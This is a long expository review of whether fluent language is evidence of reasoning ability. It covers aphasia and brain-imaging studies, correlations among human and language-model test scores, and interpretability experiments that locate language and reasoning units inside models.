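In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) looked for the same effect with better controls. They compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke in the left half of the brain with 23 people who had normal language after a similar stroke. In the main test, patients put pictures in order to tell a story, such as the stages of cooking a meal. The patients with aphasia averaged 34.8% and the others 60.8%. The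 difference remained statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area.

To check that aphasia was not just a sign of a worse injury overall, the researchers used two tests that require less reasoning. In the first, patients pointed to what was missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. Those with aphasia scored 49.0% and the others 68.5%, but the difference was not reliable after the same adjustments. In the second, patients matched photographs of faces, and the groups scored 81% and 84%.

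Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia particularly affects reasoning, but the missing-item test only weakly supports this. The raw gap was not much larger on the story test (26 points) than on the missing-item test (19.5). By the tests' own norms, more of the patients with aphasia were seriously impaired at finding missing items (18.9%) than at arranging stories (13.5%). The damaged area was also more than four times as large on average in the patients with aphasia, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. The face-matching scores are better evidence that the problem was not general.

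Scores on the story test rose only weakly with patients' ability to understand speech (a correlation of 0.27) and to repeat sentences (0.28). They did not reliably rise with fluency, which examiners rated from 0 to 10 for how smoothly and grammatically each patient spoke. In a larger group of 81 patients, Baldo and colleagues used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Patients with aphasia worked out 2.6 of 6 rules on average, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Comprehension again predicted the scores, with a correlation of 0.46, and fluency did not. So even in the study that makes the best case for a link between language and reasoning, how well patients spoke was weak evidence of how well they reasoned.

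Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and grew up in a rural area without hearing aids, sign language or school. Her family reported that she did chores, looked after younger siblings and reached every early milestone except language. At 32 she received hearing aids and began to learn English. She learned a good vocabulary but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding".

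Chelsea scored average or above on tests of finding missing items, copying patterns with blocks and solving jigsaws, but she was consistently in the impaired range on the story test. Her results were even more sharply split on a set of pattern puzzles, where she solved every puzzle that only required matching a visual pattern but just 20% of those that required working out how the parts were related.

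Chelsea's uneven scores make a general intellectual disability unlikely. They are weaker evidence that language caused the unevenness, because she had also missed all formal schooling, and schooling may help more with reasoning puzzles than with jigsaws. Her parents, who had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, scored in the normal range on a harder version of the puzzles, but they had still had several years of schooling. With only one person to study, researchers cannot separate the effects of language from those of schooling.

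### Why the patient studies disagree

The two groups disagree partly because they tested different patients. Baldo and colleagues argue that the people in the well-known case studies had lost grammar but still understood many single words, and may have kept some inner speech, which many people use to work through problems. In their own data, too, patients who had mainly lost grammar often reasoned well, and the worst performers had lost the meaning of words. In the card-sorting study, none of the seven patients with the most severe comprehension problems worked out more than one rule.

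Kean and colleagues do not fully answer this objection, because the impairments they emphasise in S.A. and G.S. are also grammatical. But Baldo and colleagues accept that grammar and reasoning are independent, and claim only that language supports reasoning, not that reasoning requires it. Grammar is a central part of formal linguistic competence, so both sides agree that the part of language most relevant to fluency is independent of reasoning.

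Kean and colleagues explain the results from large groups differently. The language areas lie next to areas that support reasoning, and a stroke damages the tissue that the blocked blood vessel supplied. A large stroke will often harm both abilities, so their scores fall together even if neither ability depends on the other. A patient who loses one ability but keeps the other is therefore better evidence about whether one depends on the other than a correlation across many patients.

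Researchers can test this explanation by looking at where the damage is. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) mapped the two networks using brain scans of healthy people, then measured how much of each network 80 patients had lost. Damage to the multiple demand network, but not to the language network, predicted lower fluid intelligence. The pattern was reversed on a test of verbal fluency.

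*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* found a compatible result in 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal lobe damage did badly on a difficult set of pattern puzzles, and damage on the right had a greater effect than damage on the left. If language were essential for these puzzles, damage on the left, where most people's language areas are, should have had the greater effect. But an earlier lesion study by Baldo and colleagues linked similar puzzles to a language region in the left temporal lobe.

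Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of brain damage. In verbal interference experiments, participants do a task while repeating syllables or words aloud, which should prevent them from talking themselves through it. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* illustrates the method with an experiment on colour. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart more easily when the shades have different names. This advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when the extra task was non-verbal. Baldo and colleagues cite similar results for reasoning, which is disrupted much more by saying nonsense aloud than by tapping a rhythm.

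The method has known weaknesses. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* warns that a verbal task may occupy more than language, and compares it to talking on the phone while driving, which can impair drivers as much as alcohol does. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* finds that researchers use such varied speaking tasks that their results are hard to compare. Kean and colleagues add that an experiment needs a non-verbal task of equal difficulty, which many published ones lack. They also note that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas that control and perceive speech, not the language network, so it may not block the use of words and grammar at all.

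Verbal interference is therefore reasonable evidence that many people use words as an aid to reasoning, though it does not show that they reason in sentences. The philosopher Guy Dove objected in The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and colleagues went too far in separating language from complex thought. He said people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it. Kean and colleagues also allow that words can help, comparing them to digits and diagrams, which let people set down a partial result and come back to it.

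### Objections to the brain scans

Other critics doubt that the brain has one language network. In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, Murphy and Woolnough (2024) say that Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev rely too much on fMRI to decide which areas are specific to language, and treat a varied set of areas as a single unit. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) state a similar position in the title of their paper, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*.

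Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call the idea of a single language network a misconception. They say that comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to made-up words is good at finding areas that process sentence structure but worse at finding other areas that process meaning. They also emphasise that much of ordinary language use happens outside the core areas. For example, someone who says "It is cold in here" may want the listener to close a window, and the listener needs the network for understanding other minds to work that out.

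If Forkel and Hagoort are right about the method, the scans in Kean and colleagues' study show that logical reasoning makes little use of the brain areas for grammar and basic word meaning. Other areas that process meaning might still contribute to both language and logical reasoning. Whether that would count as using language to reason depends partly on definitions. In Mahowald and colleagues' terms, Forkel and Hagoort's window example involves functional competence, which nobody expects to be independent of reasoning.

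Two kinds of evidence weaken these objections. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* describes a search for networks that grouped brain areas whose activity rises and falls together, without comparing sentences with anything. A candidate language network appeared in all five people in the final replication, so it is unlikely to be a product of one particular comparison. The second kind of evidence is the patients' scores. S.A. and G.S. could find hidden rules even though they could not understand simple sentences, and that result does not depend on how researchers draw the boundaries between brain networks.

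fMRI is also slow, because blood flow lags behind the activity of nerve cells. Kean and colleagues accept that the language areas might contribute briefly in a way their scans would miss, and that electrodes inside the brain might detect it.

### Fluency without matching reasoning

Patients such as S.A. refute the claim that thought needs language, but they have much less effect on the value of fluency as evidence of reasoning ability. Suppose that 99% of able reasoners speak fluently and the rest have aphasia, while 20% of poor reasoners speak fluently. Fluency is then about five times as common among able reasoners as among poor ones (a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 20), so it is useful evidence of ability. If aphasia were ten times as common, 90% of able reasoners would be fluent and the ratio would only fall to 4.5. But if 90% of poor reasoners were fluent, the ratio would fall to 99 ÷ 90,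 or 1.1, and fluency would provide almost no evidence of ability. The value of fluency as evidence therefore depends mostly on how many poor reasoners speak fluently, which studies of able people with aphasia cannot measure.

Fedorenko and colleagues note that many people with acquired brain damage have trouble reasoning and solving problems but appear to have full command of language. The lesion results suggest that these are people with damage to the multiple demand network but not the language network, who should lose fluid intelligence but keep normal speech. A listener could easily overestimate such a person. Many of the patients with damage to the right frontal lobe probably fit this description, since language depends mainly on the left side of the brain in most people. Fedorenko and colleagues add that schizophrenia can disturb reasoning while sparing language.

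People with Wernicke's aphasia often speak easily and at length, but they struggle to understand others, and much of what they say makes little sense, as an attentive listener will soon notice. They were among the worst performers in Baldo and colleagues' reasoning tests. Wernicke's aphasia therefore shows that flowing speech is poor evidence of reasoning, but it does not show the same about speech that is both well formed and meaningful.

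The most famous cases are people who have had an intellectual disability since birth or early childhood. Fedorenko and colleagues cite two genetic conditions that cause varying degrees of intellectual disability, Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. They say that the language of people with these conditions appears close to typical. They allow that there may be subtle problems, but hold that the basic abilities to understand words and build sentences are intact. One of their sources is a book by the linguist Jeni Yamada about a young woman called Laura, who spoke in long and grammatically complex sentences but could not count reliably.

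Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, also linguists, described a more striking case in the 1990s. Christopher, a British man, could not look after himself and scored far below average on most non-verbal intelligence tests, but he could read, write or hold a conversation in more than 15 languages and learned new ones remarkably quickly. His case suggests that speaking many languages is not a reliable sign of general ability.

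These cases are less clear on closer inspection. Smith and Tsimpli found that Christopher's gift was mainly for words and word endings. In the languages he learned later, his sentence structure stayed close to English, and he could translate a passage into nonsense without noticing. In 1997 the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested the claim that people with Williams syndrome have intact grammar. English speakers with the syndrome had trouble understanding sentences with one clause inside another, and French speakers with it were worse than much younger children at giving invented nouns the right grammatical gender. In a 2007 review of research on the syndrome, the psychologist Jon Brock concluded that people with it generally had grammar about as good as their non-verbal ability would predict, although they knew more words than expected.

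Down syndrome is an even weaker example. The book that Fedorenko and colleagues cite has "exceptional" in its title, and most people with the condition find grammar harder than their non-verbal ability would suggest. This is evidence that language and general ability often develop together, though rare individuals show that they don't have to.

These findings make fluency better evidence about people than the famous cases imply. Some poor reasoners do have excellent language, but researchers wrote books about Laura and Christopher because such people are unusual, and careful testing often found that their language was impaired too. Abilities that can separate in a few individuals can still be correlated across the population. Employers rely on this general pattern when they treat a candidate's clear explanation as a sign of competence, and rare exceptions don't make that unreasonable.

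The pattern need not hold for machines, because it depends on how people learn to speak well. A child learns to talk and to reason over the same years, with the same brain and largely from the same experiences, so whatever helps or harms one ability tends to affect the other. Developers can stop training a small model once its grammar is good, even if it still reasons poorly. OLMo 2 passed through such a stage early in its training. Fluent people who reason poorly are rare, but anyone with enough computing power can produce any number of fluent models that reason poorly.

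Evidence from human brains also cannot show whether language and reasoning will be separate inside a machine. An artificial network does not inherit a language area, and training might lead it to use the same parts for both tasks or separate parts, as the brain does. Kean and colleagues ask whether the division in people arose because the two tasks make different demands or is an accident of evolution, and they propose studying artificial neural networks to find out.

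## How language scores correlate with other abilities in people and in models

Two abilities can depend on separate mechanisms and still be correlated. The plumbing and wiring of a house are separate systems, but a house with good plumbing usually has good wiring too, because the same owner paid for both. A buyer who has tested only the taps can therefore make a reasonable guess about the wiring. Language and reasoning may be linked in a similar way, and if the correlation is strong enough, a language score is still a useful indicator of reasoning ability.

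### Verbal and non-verbal ability in people

Psychologists measure how closely scores on two tests are related with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and at 1, they predict the other scores perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. The average is 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of intelligence tests.

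Verbal and non-verbal scores are about as closely linked. The publishers of the 2008 Wechsler test for adults set its norms by testing 2,200 Americans. In that sample, the verbal comprehension score, which includes a vocabulary test, correlated at about 0.6 with the perceptual reasoning score, which comes from tasks such as completing patterns. Each score combines several tests, which makes it more reliable and raises the correlation somewhat.

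If scores follow bell curves, a correlation r converts into the chance that someone who is above average on one test is also above average on the other:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If two people take a vocabulary test and a reasoning test, the chance that the one with the higher vocabulary score also has the higher reasoning score is 50% when the correlation (r) between the tests is 0, 67% when it is 0.5 and 70% when it is 0.6. At r = 0.6, an employer who used vocabulary to pick the better reasoner of two applicants would do better than by tossing a coin, but would still be wrong about three times in ten.

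People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac put its usual share in people at 40% to 50%. Vocabulary is one of the tests that correlates most strongly with this factor, with a correlation (called a loading) of between 0.7 and 0.8 on the Wechsler scales.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor in 1904, thought it reflected a kind of mental energy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists later theories that explain the factor without mental energy. According to one, each test may draw on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. According to another, abilities may help one another grow, as when a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a science lesson and picks up new words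 there.

Outside influences also affect many abilities at once. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence scores by about one to five points. Lead exposure or a severe lack of iodine early in life can harm both language and reasoning. These influences would produce a correlation between the two even if the brain's language network did no reasoning.

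### General factors in model scores

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected separate factors for four kinds of ability but found only one factor besides the general one, which combined reading and knowledge.

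These figures are higher than those for people partly because the tests were long and models do not get tired, so the scores contained less random error. This probably does not explain the whole difference, since the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different result with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation. The language-modelling factor, which consisted of the BLiMP grammar test and three tests of predicting text, is the closest to formal linguistic competence. Its correlation with comprehension was 0.43, but its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, with a margin of error that included zero.

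The contrast is sharper between individual tests. Across the 29 models, grammar scores on BLiMP had a correlation of 0.15 with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Scores on a reading comprehension test, which asks a series of questions about a passage, had a correlation of 0.76 with GSM8K. Functional competence was therefore a much better indicator of mathematical ability than formal competence.

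Instruction training helps to explain why language modelling and reasoning scores diverged. Models with this training tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Instruction training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text while its own prose stays fluent, so these correlations do not mean that better reasoners wrote worse. Burnell and colleagues analysed few models, and their three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method produced much the same groups.

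Ilić and Gignac could not have found a separate language-modelling factor, because none of their 12 tests measured grammar or text prediction. The same limit applies to most newer analyses. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor, plus some remaining correlations between tests with similar content. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. These results are good evidence that models which do well on one capability test do well on others, but not that those models are also better at grammar.

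### Epoch's single scale for capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this agreement between benchmarks to rank models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

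Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models and benchmarks that link them.

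The formula also shows why an easy language test stops being informative. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, in which a model picks the word that completes an ambiguous sentence, and fixed that test's slope at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of 10 points. On a harder, hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, the same two models would score 4% and 50%, a gap of 46 points.

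The published index uses different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

A formula that uses one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. It explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, which fell only to 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. The ranking also depends little on which tests Epoch chose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an index built from a different set of benchmarks.

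This fit implies that models rank in roughly the same order on most tests, but not that one mechanism inside a model produces all its scores. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully captures capability. They found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after the main pattern that remains after removing the general dimension.

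GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant both write excellent English, but their ECI scores are far apart. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a score of 158.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, released 12 days later, scores 143.6. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 15-point gap is more than a year of progress.

### Why so many scores rise together

Larger models trained with more computing power tend to do better on almost everything, which can make scores on different tests correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how much of the general factor model size explains, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. The strongest factor explained 72% of the variation the sets had in common, and larger models tended to score higher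 on it. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The data support a weaker claim, since a correlation of 0.48 is still about as high as the average in people. Size is also not the only thing that raises every score. Two models with the same number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) may have learned from text that differs greatly in amount and quality.

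As long as increasing a model's size improves both its reading and its mathematics, this shared cause makes a good reading score evidence of mathematical ability. The correlation weakens when developers improve one without the other, for instance by rewarding an already fluent model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

Like size, release date can raise the correlations between test scores, because newer models are better at most things. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five tests, one dimension explained 90% of the variation, or 77% after Krakauer removed each test's upward trend over time. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

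Krakauer also looked at shorter periods, using four tests. The main dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason step by step. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, which may be true, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the main one would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

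Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between tests turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of how the calculation works, because a model that scores above its own general level on some tests must score below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, that alone produces an average of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with writing short programs, are more informative.

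Most of the tests also consist of written questions. A model that cannot follow a question will fail it whatever the subject, so models that read poorly score low on most of the tests, which pushes the correlations up. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence partly because none of their tests measured spatial ability. A better check would use questions that are easy to read but need an ability other than language to answer.

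### Uneven ability in capable models

Researchers at Google built a benchmark that partly does this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group without help, usually in about a minute.

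The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

Most of the drop comes from requiring so many correct answers. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time. The stricter score still matters to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work.

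Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Some imbalance was expected because 58% of the questions included a picture. An experiment by Kelly and colleagues gives stronger evidence that vision is a separate weakness. When they reduced how long Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, reasoned before answering, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Extra reasoning, a main source of recent progress, therefore helped much more with written tasks than with visual ones.

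Question types that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. However, they applied that rule to every question type, so it does not obviously explain the reversed order.

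In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, and that models may solve a problem and then fail on a slightly different version. For example, when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, models did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190 regardless of their size.

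*Humanity's First Exam* supports Mitchell's point with much newer models. In most of the question groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistakes, it made them on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that made this one different.

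Mitchell's account is compatible with the strong general factor in models. The general factor comes from comparing models with one another, whereas jaggedness comes from comparing the abilities of a single model. Even if every model is worse at vision than at mathematics, the models can rank in the same order on both. In Kelly and colleagues' results, all 18 models were less consistent on vision than on mathematical tasks, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.87. A buyer could therefore use the mathematics scores to choose the model with the best vision, but that model might still be too unreliable to count mugs.

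### How far a language score predicts the rest

A correlation also depends on how varied the group is. Height predicts basketball ability well among all adults, but poorly among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The same thing happens in *Humanity's First Exam*. Across all 18 models, scores on the reasoning and language questions correlate at about 0.84 with scores on vision. Among the nine best models, the correlation is about 0.29. That second figure is very rough, because it rests on so few models and only 18 groups of reasoning and language questions. But the correlation should fall a lot, because these nine models all scored between 74% and 89% on reasoning and language, while the full set ranged from 17% to 89%.

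How well a language score predicts other abilities depends on who or what is being compared. In people, verbal ability is a moderately good guide to other mental abilities. Among models that differ greatly in age or size, a comprehension test is probably a better guide than it is in people. A grammar test is much worse because even weak models now pass it, although finer measures, such as how well a model predicts text, may still tell models apart. The leading models of any one period nearly all use language well, so finding out whether one can read a chart or repair a program requires testing it on charts or programs.

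## Experiments inside language models

Researchers can test directly whether an open language model uses the same parts for grammar and for reasoning, which correlations between test scores cannot show. They can read and change the value of every artificial neuron while the model runs, whereas neurologists have to wait for patients whose strokes happen to damage the right area. Kean and colleagues proposed experiments of this kind on models to learn about the human brain. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might become better at functional tasks if they handled form and function separately, either because developers built the separation in or because training produced it.

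### Finding the parts that do a task

An LLM processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each word. A neuron's activation is the number it produces at a given point in the text.

A competent speaker continues the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys". To find the neurons behind this choice in a language model, researchers write a second prompt, "The key on the cabinet", which differs only in having a singular subject and changes the correct verb to "is". The two prompts form a minimal pair.

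1. They run the model on both prompts and record every activation.
2. They run it again on "The keys on the cabinet", but replace one neuron's activation with its value from "The key on the cabinet". This step is called activation patching.
3. They measure how far the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls. A large fall means that the choice depends on information this neuron carries.

A large model has millions of neurons, so patching each one separately would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

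attribution = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation adds 0.4 to the preference for "are". The activations differ by 1.5, so the neuron's score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds to the plural but doesn't affect the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. The formula assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only reliable for small changes.

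Researchers therefore check the estimate with ablation, which means disabling the chosen neurons and seeing which abilities get worse. The simplest method sets the neurons' activations to zero, but many neurons are rarely at zero, so this can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the task. Inserting values from the alternative prompt avoids this problem because the model produces those values in normal use.

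### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the comparison neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They then disabled those units and, as an illustration, asked five of the models to continue "The quick brown fox".

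The intact models all completed the phrase with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units disabled, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still completed the phrase correctly when the researchers disabled the same number of randomly chosen units instead. Across ten models, disabling the most language-selective 0.125% of units noticeably lowered average scores on grammar tests.

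The method worked less well for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Disabling these units should harm performance on difficult mathematics questions most, but it clearly did so in only three of ten models. To find social units, they compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and found specialised units in four of ten models. They used only one benchmark for each ability and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, so they may have missed specialisation that other tests or larger models would reveal.

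In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubted even the result for language. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick out these neurons whatever they do, and setting them to zero would produce gibberish. The comparison with random units does not rule this out, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from those left after selecting the language units.

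Other results make it unlikely that all the selected units were of this kind. The selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code, and small samples of them predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. The ablation results are still weak evidence that language is separate from reasoning, since a model that can only repeat "fool" will fail every task. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand a question, and so cannot do any task posed in words.

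### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method to look for circuits, small sets of a model's connections that can do a task almost on their own. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace the values outside the circuit with those from the alternative prompt. If the model still gives the original answer, the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas ablation alone shows only that a part is needed.

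They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on alternative prompt) ÷ (full model's score − score on alternative prompt)

For example, suppose the full model's preference for "are" over "is" measures 0.8, and the alternative prompt changes this to −0.8. A circuit that keeps the preference at 0.56 recovers 1.36 of the 1.6 difference, so its faithfulness is 85%. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

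The study covered five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plural of an invented noun such as "trult". The five functional tasks included naming capital cities, remembering which box held an apple, and choosing a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. The average size of the circuits ranged from 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

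Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task can do another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
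| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than other pairs did. They should have overlapped heavily if these models had one language network like the brain's. Hanna and colleagues concluded that a single, unified language circuit "remains elusive". Closely related tasks may share more, since *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement.

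Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to a division between formal and functional tasks. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same kind, although they still recovered only a small part of the full model's performance. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual neurons instead of connections, the formal tasks formed a distinct group. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends more on the connections that affect performance most. Faithfulness is more relevant for judging capability because it measures what a circuit can do.

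Reading English does not explain most of the overlap between formal and functional circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested this by adding two tasks without ordinary language: sums written in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =", and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, almost as much as the other functional circuits did. Much of the overlap came from connections between the blocks of neurons, which every circuit used in every layer. Researchers still dispute the role of these blocks.

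### Forty-six tasks in larger models

The clearest evidence of separation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 8 language tasks and 38 tasks of functional competence. The functional tasks covered three domains, each of which depends on a different network in the human brain: formal reasoning (20 tasks on arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9 tasks) and social reasoning (9 tasks).

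Every task used minimal pairs. In one arithmetic pair, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. In a physical pair, a torch shines on charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which reflects it. In a social pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the task is to identify how Ali feels. For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most.

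Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. If each task has 1,000 neurons, that is about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. The domains are largely separate, but tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than chance would produce, since two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.05%.

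Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the answers by patching the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Fall on tasks in other domains (points) |
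|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically reliable in three of the four domains, but not in social reasoning. All six models showed the same overall pattern.

The language result seems to contradict the finding that a model without its language units can do nothing. Part of the explanation is that Han and colleagues disabled neurons much more gently. They patched the language neurons by replacing their values during the sum 86 + 15 with those from 86 + 16. A neuron that helps the model read both sums in the same way would barely change, so the test could miss its contribution. Setting neurons to zero tests this better. Han and colleagues tried it in only one model, where zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on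 the others. The separation remained, although the damage to language was less than half as large as with patching.

Both experiments affected very few neurons. In the same model, patching the top 5% of neurons for a task instead of the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains. The most important neurons are therefore specialised, while a much larger number of less important ones contribute to several kinds of task. If a model lost a large share of the neurons it uses for language, its reasoning would probably get worse too.

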